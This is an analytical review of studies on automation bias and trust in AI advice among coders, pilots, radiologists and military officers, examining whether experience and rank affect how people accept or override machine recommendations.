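Years of service reflect both how much practice a person has had and how much responsibility they carry. Wang, Gao and Agarwal (2019) separated the two in *Friend or Foe?*. They developed an AI tool for medical coders, who translate patients' records into standard codes, and studied its use at a publicly traded company. They measured narrow experience by how much of the specific task a coder had done, and broad experience by seniority.

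Coders with more practice at the task gained more from the AI, but senior coders gained less than junior ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to lower trust in the AI, which they think came from senior coders' broader responsibilities rather than seniority itself. INFORMS, which published the final paper, adds in its press release *Artificial Intelligence Will Not Put You Out of Work* (2023) that senior staff were more sensitive to the AI's imperfections. Ritu Agarwal explains in the release that they care about the organisation and see the risks of relying on the AI.

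This is close to what the IT veterans said about accountability, and it suggests another explanation for their results. At the technology company, staff with more years of experience generally held higher posts, so "years of experience" measured both practice and responsibility. If the benefit of practice levels off while caution keeps growing with responsibility, the gain from the tool will rise with experience and then fall, which is what happened. Allen and Choudhury found the same pattern among staff at the middle of the company's three levels, so promotion alone doesn't explain it, but responsibilities can grow without a promotion.

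The difference between task experience and seniority matters when an organisation decides who should work with AI. A study that recorded only length of service could not distinguish someone who has coded thousands of charts from someone who spent the same years moving into supervision. These results suggest the first would gain more from the tool. But neither company could assign experience at random, and people who rise to senior posts may differ from those who stay in routine work in other ways that affect their trust in AI.

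### Advice from language models

The tools in these studies were much simpler than current language models, which can explain a recommendation and answer questions about it. Allen and Choudhury predict that experienced staff will resist less when they can examine an algorithm's reasoning, so a language model might remove the veterans' objection to following advice without knowing the reasons for it. But it could also explain a wrong answer convincingly, and experts would then be giving up useful caution.

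Experts can also turn down a chatbot's advice by never asking for it. In Qazi and colleagues' trial of AI-trained doctors, about 30% didn't consult the chatbot, although they were free to. Most laboratory experiments can't detect this kind of rejection, because participants have to see the advice before giving a final answer.

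## Does experience protect people from bad machine advice?

Experience gives people only partial protection from bad machine advice. When a machine gave radiologists wrong suggestions, the most experienced did more than twice as well as the beginners but still misread over half of those cases. Skilled people can reject good advice, as the IT veterans did, and also follow bad advice.

### Pilots and the habit of checking

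Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had pilots of aircraft with computerised displays fly scenarios in which they could miss a problem that the automation had missed, or follow the automation into a mistake. Varying how far the pilots had to answer for their performance made no significant difference, but pilots who said they felt personally accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors.

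Mosier and colleagues found that link only in a later analysis of the results, so it is weaker evidence than the experiment itself. Pilots who had flown well may also have been more willing to say they felt accountable.

Pilots also tended to remember signs of a problem that had not been there. They knew what a real fault should look like and may have filled in the missing signs from that knowledge. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that rely on experienced people's accounts of their decisions, including the interviews with F-16 pilots about their collision-avoidance system.

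Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment that tested whether automation itself causes missed problems by including a comparison group that worked without it. Eighty students did a simplified flying task in which they tracked a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button at points on a map and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Forty of them also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map never were.

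The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Average number of correct responses | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| 12 events it missed or got wrong | 11.8 | 5.6 |
| All 100 events | 83.7 | 88.7 |

Students with the aid missed 2.4 of the six unannounced events on average, compared with 0.2 for students without it. They also followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, although a glance at the gauges or map would have shown the mistake. Students with the aid did better overall only because it was usually right. On these figures, it would have done more harm than good if it had failed on more than about one event in five, although students might have relied less on a less reliable aid.

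Low trust did not prevent these errors. Students with the aid estimated that its instructions were correct 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, and still followed most of the wrong ones. Students who believed the aid was now responsible for watching the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

Students who thought the aid often gave wrong instructions made fewer errors. Skitka writes at one point that people who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest, but her own correlations contradict this. The correlations also don't establish that doubt made students more careful, because students who checked the gauges would have noticed more of the aid's mistakes, which could have caused their doubt.

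In a second experiment, Skitka randomly assigned 144 students to different kinds of training. Those who learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them followed 2.6 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. Telling students they must verify every instruction did not reliably help, nor did displaying the word "Verify" or adding a second crew member. None of these measures reduced omission errors.

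Unlike the trial of AI-trained doctors, this experiment included people without the training. But Skitka counted only errors, so the training may just have made students more suspicious of the aid.

Professional pilots have far more practice than students, but not all of it is practice at catching a machine's mistakes. Casner (2014) found that pilots who use automation keep their instrument-scanning and aircraft-control skills reasonably well. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the next navigational step or recognising that an instrument had failed. Their performance on these tasks was linked to how often their minds wandered while the automation was on. Total flight hours include both time spent watching the automation closely and time spent thinking about something else.

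### Twelve wrong suggestions in forty mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists at three levels of experience to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They gave the radiologists suggested ratings and said these came from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

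| Radiologists | Correct when suggestion was right | Correct when suggestion was wrong | Implied accuracy on the 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the machine's suggestion was right, so a trial with a machine that never made mistakes would have shown almost no benefit from experience. Experience helped when the machine was wrong, and most of the benefit was in the most experienced group.

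The last column is the average of the other two, weighted by the number of right and wrong suggestions. A person who copied every suggestion would have rated 70% of the 40 mammograms correctly. Only the very experienced radiologists matched that. The other two groups would have done better by copying the machine than by combining its suggestions with their own judgement.

Inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely than the other two groups to follow the machine when it rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was. This error can lead to unnecessary tests. The military equivalent is accepting a false report that something is hostile.

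As in the trial of AI-trained doctors, part of the gap between cases with right and wrong suggestions may be due to the right ones helping. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated, so the study measured how radiologists responded to what they believed was AI advice, not to a working product. Ten correct suggestions in a row gave them a reason to trust it, and they then had only 40 cases to notice that it was wrong 30% of the time.

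### Specialists and non-specialists

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight cases with written advice that was right in six and wrong in two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

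Unlike most experiments on advice, this one didn't ask for a first answer, so the doctors saw the advice together with the X-ray.

Accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher with right advice than with wrong advice for the radiologists, and about 38 points higher for the others. This gap mainly measures how readily people agree with advice, so the similar figures are weak evidence that specialist training gave no protection. Someone who agreed with everything would have a gap of 100 points, and someone who could always tell right advice from wrong would have no gap.

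Gaube and colleagues also report how many doctors followed both pieces of wrong advice and how many rejected both. Readers can use those figures to work out how often each group followed right and wrong advice.

| | Radiologists | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Followed both pieces of wrong advice | 28% | 42% |
| Followed one | 44% | 41% |
| Followed neither | 28% | 17% |
| Share of wrong advice followed | 50% | 62% |
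| Share of right advice followed | about 90% | about 75% |
| d′ | 1.3 | 0.4 |

The radiologists were much better at telling right advice from wrong, as their higher d′ shows. They also agreed with more of the advice overall, about 80% compared with 72%, so the accuracy gap understates their skill. But they still accepted half of the wrong advice. The researchers also counted any disagreement with wrong advice as correct, even though some who rejected it may have reached another wrong diagnosis.

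Gaube and colleagues conclude that doctors vary widely in how susceptible they are to wrong advice, and call those who followed it both times "susceptible". But with only two pieces of wrong advice per doctor, chance could produce most of this variation. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of following each piece, about a quarter would follow both and another quarter neither, which is close to the actual figures. None of the personal characteristics the study measured, including years of practice, predicted who was susceptible, which isn't surprising if the label mostly reflects luck.

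Radiologists with more years of practice had higher average accuracy across the eight cases. But about 70% of the radiologists were under 35, so the study provides little evidence about veterans.

The supposed source of the advice had no significant effect on accuracy. Radiologists rated advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought it came from AI, but they followed it just as readily. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* used the same materials with only correct advice and found no convincing sign of this aversion. Doctors in the earlier study may have rated the advice lower because they had seen the supposed AI make mistakes.

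### Brain scans and treatment plans

Newer studies have added a reading without AI, so the harm can be measured more directly. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers assessed 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels), both with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there.

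When they read the scans without the AI's false marks, all three experience groups rated between 60% and 63% of them as unremarkable. When they saw the marks, this fell to 23% among inexperienced readers and 47% among moderately experienced ones, but stayed at 63% among the very experienced. On this measure, the very experienced readers were no better than the inexperienced ones at reading the scans without the AI, but the false marks swayed them less. Each group made only 30 ratings under each condition, so the study can't rule out a small effect on the most experienced readers.

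Bad advice may also lead people to the wrong action even when they classify the case correctly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists received wrong risk estimates from a language model. Their accuracy in choosing a BI-RADS category did not fall significantly, but they chose the right next step for the patient less often. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the right category, they changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate.

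The military equivalent would be an analyst who correctly identifies a vehicle as civilian but then follows a machine's assessment that it is a threat. An experiment that recorded only the identification, as the aircraft task does, would miss this error. All the participants were trainees, so the study can't show whether experienced radiologists would have kept to the right plan.

In older studies, the machine's advice came as category labels and marks, but language models can also recommend a plan and justify it. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, confident text could make automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. The trial of AI-trained doctors did not test it either, because no group received the same errors as plain labels.

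### The same expert on easy and hard cases

Gaube and colleagues' results also varied by case. On one of the eight cases, both groups did well even with wrong advice. Performance was much worse with wrong advice than with right advice on two cases where the disease was in places doctors often overlook, behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. Doctors had to know where to look to reject wrong advice on those cases.

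An expert can therefore have good reasons to dismiss a machine on easy cases and depend on it on hard ones. Suppose that an analyst and a machine each label a vehicle friendly or hostile, and that their errors are unrelated. If A is the analyst's accuracy alone and M is the machine's, then when they disagree:

chance that the machine is right = M(1 − A) / [M(1 − A) + A(1 − M)]

| Invented figures | Analyst alone | Machine | Chance that the machine is right when they disagree |
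|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 98% | 90% | 16% |
| Blurred image, machine unaffected | 65% | 90% | 83% |
| Blurred image, machine affected too | 65% | 60% | 45% |

The analyst should overrule the machine on clear images, and follow it on blurred ones if it copes with blur. If blur makes the machine worse as well, the analyst should keep their own answer. An analyst who knows only the machine's overall accuracy can't tell whether it copes with blur, and will tend to follow it where its advice is worst. The same analyst could therefore look averse to algorithms in an experiment with clear images and biased towards them in one with blurred images.

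Checking also takes time. Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) lists workload, machine reliability and machine consistency among the factors that affect how well people monitor a machine. If an officer has 120 recommendations to review in an eight-hour shift and a proper check takes six minutes, checking them all would take 12 hours. At least a third will go without a proper check, however experienced the officer is.

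In that situation, experience can still help the officer choose which recommendations to check. The officer's doubts may be a useful guide, because doctors in both groups in Gaube and colleagues' study were less confident in their diagnoses when they were wrong. But the officer may have no doubts about an error that looks like a routine case.

Even with enough time, a person who has used a reliable machine for years may reasonably stop checking it. If a check always finds a mistake, it is worth making when:

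chance of a mistake × cost of a mistake > cost of the check

If a check takes six minutes and a mistake wastes ten hours of work, checking is worthwhile when the machine is wrong more than 1% of the time. A new operator who expects it to be wrong 3% of the time should check everything, but should stop checking after coming to believe that it is wrong only 0.5% of the time.

The operator who stops checking also stops learning how reliable the machine is. If the enemy starts using decoys and the error rate rises to 5%, an operator who still checked would soon notice. One who relied on the old rate would see no mistakes and might take that as more evidence that the machine is reliable. Zerilli argues that attention drifts when a machine rarely fails, which is another reason long use can make people less vigilant. But the operator in this example stops checking even though their attention hasn't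 drifted, which suggests that telling people to concentrate would not be enough.

One remedy is to check some recommendations at random, even when each check seems a waste of time. If an officer spent an hour each shift checking 10 of the 120 recommendations, and the machine's error rate were 5%, the officer would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one mistake in a shift and a 92% chance within five shifts (1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92). A single officer would need several days to notice a change in the error rate, but six officers who pooled their results could notice it within a day.

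### Staff work, where mistakes come to light late

Lessons from cockpits and radiology apply best to military tasks whose answers someone can check. A radiologist may later learn from a biopsy whether a suspicious shadow was cancer, but a staff officer may wait weeks to find out whether a building was really a command post, or never find out.

Such feedback also tends to be one-sided. Suppose a machine nominates 100 buildings as command posts, and an officer approves 80 and rejects 20. Assessments after the strikes may show which of the 80 were mistakes, but probably nobody will investigate the 20, so the officer won't learn whether rejecting them was right. The officer also won't have a list of the command posts that the machine failed to nominate, so omission errors may stay hidden until the enemy uses those posts.

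Debriefings may not fill the gap. If experienced officers remember evidence that fits their decision, as Mosier and colleagues' pilots did, a review based on their recollections will overestimate how much they checked. Records of which sources each officer opened before approving a target would be better evidence.

The way a system stores its advice may also affect whether people follow it. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of lung-cancer detection, wrong AI results misled radiologists less when the researchers told them that the results would not stay in the patient's file, and also when the AI drew a box around the suspicious area, which gave them something specific to check. A headquarters needs a log of the machine's recommendations to investigate mistakes, but the log may make officers more reluctant to disagree with the machine.

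A staff could create its own feedback by mixing old cases with known outcomes into the queue, some with wrong recommendations. This would show how often each officer catches the machine's mistakes, how often they reject good advice, and whether either rate changes with experience. The old cases would have to look like the current ones, or officers would learn to recognise the test. The method would work only for tasks with known answers.

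## Do senior officers trust AI less than junior ones?

Trainee US officers trusted military AI more than officers at the war colleges did, according to a late 2023 survey reported in *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024). Lushenko doesn't report how large the difference was. Among the senior officers, rank seems to have mattered little. Both groups rated hypothetical systems and didn't have to decide whether to take a machine's advice.

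### Nine features chosen at random

The US armed forces draw their future generals and admirals from the students at the war colleges. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the army's college in Pennsylvania and the navy's in Rhode Island (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). Most of the officers were between 36 and 55, and the sample leaned towards the middle and upper ranks, which in the army means majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels.

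The survey was a conjoint experiment, in which people judge things whose features vary at random. Each officer read about a large war in which US Army forces adopt a new AI-enabled technology against an equally strong enemy. The survey software randomly set nine features of the technology.

| Feature | Options |
|---|---|
| Platform | Ground, air or space |
| Purpose | Strikes, or non-lethal tasks such as intelligence collection |
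| Precision | Moderate, substantial or maximum |
| Control | Manual, shared between human and machine, or fully autonomous |
| Civilian deaths | From 0–2 to 1,000 or more |
| Soldiers saved | From 0–2 to several hundred or more |
| Contribution to the mission | Low, medium or high |
| Regulation | None, US or international |
| Another country using it | China, Russia, Turkey, France, Israel or Saudi Arabia |

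The officer rated their trust in the technology from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust) for nine different combinations in turn.

Lushenko could estimate the effect of precision by comparing the average ratings of systems with maximum and moderate precision. Both sets had a similar mix of the other eight features, so any difference between the averages should come from precision. He converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral and a difference of 0.1 equals 0.4 points on the original scale.

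He received nearly 100 usable responses containing over 800 ratings. *Trust but verify*, first published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes the same survey as the 2026 paper, so the three publications count as one piece of evidence.

### Civilian deaths mattered most

The table compares pairs of options for the features that made a clear difference. Lushenko reports the differences and most of the averages, and the figures marked "about" are calculated from these.

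| Feature | Less trusted | Average trust | More trusted | Average trust | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | Highest number | 0.47 | 0–2 | about 0.78 | 0.31 |
| Precision | Moderate | 0.59 | Maximum | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Control | Fully autonomous | 0.59 | Shared | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| Regulation | None | about 0.58 | International | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Purpose | Strikes | about 0.61 | Intelligence collection | 0.68 | 0.07 |
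| Contribution to the mission | Medium | about 0.62 | High | 0.67 | 0.05 |

The number of civilian deaths affected officers' trust almost three times as much as precision did. Officers preferred shared control to both full autonomy and fully manual control. They particularly disliked fully autonomous systems that carry out strikes. One officer wanted such a system to be more than 95% accurate if there was no human to hold accountable.

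Lushenko emphasises international regulation, but US regulation did almost as well (0.66), and the difference could easily be chance. The results show that officers wanted some outside control of the technology, but they are weak evidence of whom officers wanted to exercise it.

The platform made no clear difference. Nor did it matter which other country used the technology, even when that country was China or Russia.

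### What the officers were rating

The ratings Lushenko reports are more favourable than his conclusion that service members question the merits of working with AI suggests. The three averages for precision (0.59, 0.62 and 0.70) imply an overall average of about 0.64, or roughly 3.5 on the original five-point scale, which is slightly on the trusting side. Of the averages he reports, only the one for systems that killed the most civilians is below neutral.

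Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. But before rating the system, the officers read how many civilians it had killed. Someone could be quite sure how a weapon will behave and still give it a low score for killing a thousand people. So the scores probably reflect approval as well as trust.

It is also debatable whether the survey measured trust in AI for strategic decisions, as the 2026 paper claims. The officers judged technology that troops use in battle, for tasks such as strikes or relaying messages, not systems that advise generals on whether to escalate a crisis. In 2024 Lushenko described the same ratings as trust in AI "on the battlefield". He argues that officers probably apply similar standards at every level of war, but suggests that researchers who disagree could add scenarios about deterrence or ending a war.

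Lushenko acknowledges that some combinations made little sense, such as a communications relay that kills civilians. Officers who saw the same scenario at the start and end of the survey gave matching answers 87% of the time, which suggests they were paying attention. But he set the minimum time for an attentive response at one minute, which is less than a second for each of the 81 features in the nine scenarios.

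The survey can't show whether officers defer to machines, although Lushenko says it contradicts claims that service members do so uncritically. An officer may give autonomous weapons a low score and still accept a target that a machine recommends. The West Point cadets trusted AI about as much as the young civilians did, yet they followed its wrong advice far less often. So a gap in trust between colonels and lieutenants would be weak evidence of which group overrides AI more.

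### Rank among the war-college officers

Lushenko writes that trust can vary across ranks "to a limited degree", and he takes this as a sign that a long military career gives senior officers similar views. In the text, he doesn't give the size of the difference or say which ranks were more trusting.

A study may find a small difference between ranks because officers hold similar views, or because it sampled a narrow band of ranks. If majors and colonels at a war college answer alike, that doesn't show how lieutenants, who might be twenty years younger, or generals would answer.

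The sample was also much better suited to comparing system features than ranks. Every officer rated both more and less precise systems, so all 800 ratings help measure the effect of precision. But each officer has only one rank, so the comparison between ranks uses a sample of about 100 people.

Suppose officers' average trust scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 (an invented figure). If half of the 100 officers were junior and half senior, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 0.08. If only 15 were junior, the margin would be about 0.11, as large as the effect of moving from moderate to maximum precision. Rank could therefore matter as much as precision, and the survey might not detect it.

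Lushenko reports that only one of the other influences he examined made a difference. Officers who wanted Congress to approve the use of AI scored 0.14 higher on trust. He accepts results that chance would produce up to 10% of the time. If he had tested ten unrelated characteristics by that standard and none mattered, there would still be a 65% chance that at least one appeared to (1 − 0.9^10), so the result about Congress needs a second survey to confirm it.

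### Cadets were more trusting

In November 2023 Lushenko extended the experiment to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains American university students to become officers. The cadets, who gave over 4,000 ratings, trusted the technology more than the war-college officers did. They were also more willing to accept systems that misidentified more targets, especially when those systems contributed most to the mission.

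Lushenko says that the cadets' trust did not come from misplaced optimism, and that they understood the systems would make mistakes but thought success was worth the risk. But cadets who had never dealt with the aftermath of a mistaken strike might also give too little weight to false identifications, which would produce the same ratings. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by asking cadets, before they rate a less accurate system, to estimate how many people it would wrongly target.

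The result also doesn't mean that cadets accept AI without question. *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), by Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow, starts from the common assumption that junior personnel will trust AI in future wars. Lushenko cites the study as evidence that service members don't want to hand decisions over to machines entirely. In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, he discusses with Sparrow and Henschke the popular idea of "digital natives", people who have used computers all their lives, and argues that cadets may be as much "digital immigrants", who have to learn their way around a new technology.

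Sparrow makes a different objection. People who grow up with a technology may trust it more because they understand it better than their elders and see that the old fears were silly, or because they have stopped noticing problems that worried their elders for good reason. Armies therefore shouldn't simply adopt the attitudes of their youngest members.

The cadets' generation may not be keen on AI in general, either. Lushenko cites Merriman's 2023 report for the consultancy Ernst & Young, which describes people born between 1997 and 2007 as sceptical of AI. That range would include most of the cadets. They may be sceptical of AI in general but still trust military AI more than officers twice their age do, or students who choose officer training may differ from others of their generation.

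### Age, generation, rank and role

Lushenko suggests that generational differences complicate trust across the ranks. But the war-college students were also older than the cadets, held higher ranks and had different jobs. Any of these four differences could explain the gap, and they lead to different expectations about the cadets he surveyed.

| If the gap comes from | Then the cadets of 2023 should |
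|---|---|
| Age | Become less trusting as they get older, whatever their rank |
| Generation | Remain more trusting, even as war-college students in the 2040s |
| Rank | Become less trusting when they are promoted, unlike friends of the same age who are not |
| Role | Become more or less trusting according to the job they do |

A survey from a single year can't separate age from generation, because age is the year of the survey minus the year of birth. In a survey from the end of 2023, for example, no statistical control can compare 45-year-olds born in 1978 with 45-year-olds born in 2002, who won't reach that age until 2047.

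Following the cadets for twenty years would help, but AI and public opinion about it will change in that time. If the cadets' trust falls by 2033, they may have grown more cautious with age, or everyone may have lost faith after a well-known failure. Researchers would need to survey new cadets and older officers in the same years to see whether their trust fell too.

Opinions can change quickly even among officers at the same stage of their careers. In *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen (2026) surveyed 134 students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course between 2023 and 2025, with a response rate of 69%. The students had served for ten to fifteen years. Turunen and Keinonen asked them whether the armed forces should limit AI to routine data collection and monitoring, and report a significant change in the answers in autumn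 2025, when most officers wanted to use AI as widely as possible. Many thought limits would only give the enemy an advantage.

Officers of similar seniority gave noticeably different answers within about two years, though part of the change may come from different people taking the course each year. Changing opinion can't explain the gap between Lushenko's two surveys, which took place only a month apart, but it does mean that figures from 2023 may be a poor guide to what either group thinks now.

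Role can matter as much as rank. A 2019 study by Macdonald and Schneider found that troops preferred crewed aircraft to drones when soldiers on the ground were under fire. According to Lushenko, the people surveyed included the specialists who direct air strikes from the ground and the observers who help them. Drone operators disputed the findings. A ground controller and a drone operator of the same age and rank could still disagree, because one is responsible for the soldiers under fire and the other knows the drone. The study concerns remotely piloted aircraft, not AI, so it shows only that soldiers' trust in a machine can depend on how dangerous the situation is.

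War-college officers also have more reason than cadets to think about blame. Many have been to war and made decisions about drones, and those who go on to command will have to answer for a strike that kills civilians. The senior medical coders and IT staff who took less advice from their tools had similar concerns about responsibility. To separate the effect of accountability from that of age, Lushenko could ask both groups to imagine that they are accountable for the system in half of the scenarios and only operate it in the other half. If accountability lowers trust in both groups, the gap between them may be due more to responsibility than to generation.

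None of the US and Finnish officer surveys included enlisted soldiers, who often operate the equipment. An experienced sergeant may be as old as a major and have used similar systems for as long, but has a lower rank. Including sergeants would be one of the easier ways to separate the effects of age and rank.

### Surveys in Finland, Britain and Australia

The Finnish officers supported AI for demanding military tasks as long as a human remained involved in decisions. One question, close to decision support, was whether they could rely directly on an AI-generated common operational picture, the shared view of friendly and enemy forces that a headquarters uses to make decisions. Many would do so only if the system had been thoroughly tested, had proved reliable in practice and worked in a way they could understand. Some thought AI's picture would often be better than a human's, but still wanted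 a person to interpret it.

Turunen and Keinonen told the officers to assume that the uses they described were legal and that other NATO countries had approved them. The answers therefore don't reflect concern about a lack of regulation, which Lushenko's survey found lowered trust, and may be more favourable as a result. All of Turunen and Keinonen's officers were of similar seniority, so their survey can't show whether higher ranks trust AI less.

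Lushenko cites a study at Britain's Joint Services Command and Staff College as showing that senior British officers judge military AI by much the same factors as his own respondents. But that study, *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere* (Miron, Sattler and colleagues, 2025), is about using science or technology to take a person's abilities beyond their normal limits. Miron and colleagues asked 43 serving personnel and nine focus groups how important and appropriate nine ethical principles were, including informed consent and privacy. Officers' views on altering soldiers' bodies or minds are not evidence of how far they trust a machine's recommendation.

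In 2019, Galliott and Wyatt studied the attitudes of Australian Defence Force Academy cadets towards autonomous weapons. Because the study concerned trainees, it can't show whether senior Australian officers would have answered differently.

### Supporting a system without trusting it

Officers sometimes approve of AI systems they do not trust. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports a second experiment at the two war colleges, also from October 2023. Lushenko calls the nine-feature survey a separate study, though some officers may have taken part in both.

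This time he varied only two things: whether the AI made tactical decisions on the battlefield or strategic ones about the war as a whole, and whether a human or a machine oversaw it. The combinations give four types of warfare, some named after creatures from Greek myth, such as the centaur, which has a human head on a horse's body, and the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body.

| | Human oversight | Machine oversight |
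|---|---|---|
| Tactical decisions | Centaur | Minotaur |
| Strategic decisions | Mosaic | Singleton |

Each officer read about one type of warfare, or a baseline scenario that specified neither the level nor the oversight, and rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from 1 to 5. Compared with the baseline, trust was 18.8% lower for singleton warfare and 10.5% lower for mosaic warfare, and support was 18.3% lower for singleton warfare.

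The gap between support and trust appeared mostly in minotaur warfare, where a machine controls troops in battle. Officers supported it more than any other type, and their support was significantly higher than their trust. Lushenko suggests that they expect such systems to shorten the time between finding a target and firing at it, which US commanders consider vital in a war with a strong enemy. He thinks officers may also feel obliged to support this form of warfare against their own preferences. In the podcast, he says senior officers have learned to support technology they distrust because their leaders call it game-changing.

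Besides obligation, officers might support an AI system they don't trust because it is better than the alternative. Suppose that a base's current defences stop 40 of every 100 attacking drones, and an AI system that works without human approval would stop 60. An officer should support buying it, because 20 fewer drones would get through. She would also be right not to trust it, because trust, as Lushenko defines it, depends on whether the system will do what people expect of it, and this one would still miss 40 of every 100 drones.

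Lushenko could test the two explanations by asking officers privately whether they think the AI would do better than the system it replaces. If its supporters think so, that belief could explain their support. If they expect it to do no better, social pressure becomes the more likely explanation.

A smaller problem is that every scenario involved AI. Officers may also support a new tank or radio more than they trust it, since people can reasonably want equipment they have not yet seen work. Without a group that judged non-AI technology, the experiment can't show that the gap between support and trust is specific to AI.

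Officers who feared that the United States would fall behind other countries in adopting AI trusted it more. But in the nine-feature survey, telling officers that China or Russia used the technology did not raise their trust. The second result is better evidence about cause, because the software chose the country at random. The first may arise because officers who already like AI are more likely to worry about falling behind.

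More highly educated officers trusted AI less. Lushenko suggests that greater or more specialised knowledge makes people question what AI can do in war. Education also tends to rise with rank, because officers take further courses as their careers advance. If a survey finds less trust among colonels, the difference could be due to their extra schooling.

The gap between support and trust also makes it hard to predict from surveys how an army will use AI. A colonel who supports a system but distrusts it may approve it for her brigade and closely check the recommendations she receives, while her lieutenants may know only that she approved it.

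## Does rank stop juniors from challenging a machine their seniors have endorsed?

There appears to be no published experiment that gives subordinates advice from an AI system and varies whether a superior has endorsed the system. Kahn and colleagues leave the role of standing procedures to future experiments with teams. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* describes an imagined operating theatre in 2030 where a machine suggests a step that some of the team oppose, and raises the question of how they should settle the disagreement.

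The indirect evidence, from office workers, flight crews, intensive-care doctors and mock malpractice cases, suggests that a second person often misses a machine's mistakes even when the two people hold equal rank. It also suggests that less experienced people ask seniors for help more often, which helps little if the senior has already agreed with the machine.

At West Point, the advice came from a "team member" of no stated rank, so a cadet who rejected it was not defying a superior. In a headquarters, a lieutenant may receive a target that a machine has recommended and a colonel has approved. If she removes it from the list, she rejects the colonel's decision as well as the machine's recommendation.

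### Obedience, evidence and blame

A superior's endorsement could influence the lieutenant in three ways. She might think the machine is wrong but obey, because the decision belongs to the colonel. She might take the colonel's approval as evidence that the machine is right. Or she might fear the consequences of overriding it and being wrong.

The Modern War Institute's *The System and the Singularity* lists five sources of authority in organisations: position, knowledge, personal relationships, the power to coerce and the power to reward. A machine's authority comes mainly from knowledge. A colonel who endorses the machine adds the authority of her position, and perhaps her power to coerce and reward.

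Each explanation makes different predictions about what the lieutenant privately thinks and when the endorsement will matter most.

| Explanation | What the junior privately thinks | Influence is strongest when | Influence weakens when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience | The machine is wrong | The senior gives an order | The senior invites challenges |
| Evidence | The machine is probably right | The senior is skilled and judged the case separately | The senior approves nearly everything |
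| Blame | The machine may be wrong, but overriding it is risky | The senior will know who overrode it | Overrides are anonymous or carry no penalty |

To separate persuasion, fear of blame and obedience, researchers could ask juniors for a private answer after the official one. If juniors still disagree with the machine in private, the endorsement hasn't persuaded them. Making the official answer anonymous would then help to separate fear of blame from obedience.

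It can be sensible to treat a senior's endorsement as evidence and defer to it. Suppose a lieutenant identifies vehicles correctly 75% of the time and a machine does so 80% of the time. The lieutenant calls a vehicle friendly, and the machine calls it hostile. If their errors are unrelated, the machine is right in 57% of such disagreements. The invented figures below show how much a colonel's view should add.

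| What the colonel did | Chance that the machine is right |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% |
| Praised the system in general | 57% |
| Approved this recommendation, as she does with 95% of right ones and 85% of wrong ones | 60% |
| Called the vehicle hostile without seeing the machine's answer, and is right 80% of the time | 84% |

The colonel's general praise for the machine gives the lieutenant no new information if she already knows how accurate it is. Approval of a particular recommendation gives her little if the colonel also approves most wrong ones. Only a separate judgement should change her mind much, and she may not know which kind of endorsement she has received. If she mistakes routine approval for a separate judgement, she will trust the machine too much, even though she is reasoning sensibly from what she believes.

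Lushenko points out that people sometimes trust AI "by proxy", because they have watched others use it. He adds that such trust may be partly for show, and expects the pressure to be powerful in the armed forces, where leaders set the norms for subordinates' behavior. His survey of war-college officers didn't test this, because the only other users it mentioned were foreign countries, which have no authority over an American officer.

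*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) describes an experiment on moral decisions in which an AI that gave reasons swayed people about as much as a human majority did. An AI that gave answers without reasons had little influence. In the paper's interpretation, people followed the majority because of social pressure, without really accepting its view, while the AI's reasons may change minds more lastingly. A language model backed by a commander could combine reasons with social pressure, but the majority in this experiment had no formal power over anyone.

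### When the boss uses the tool

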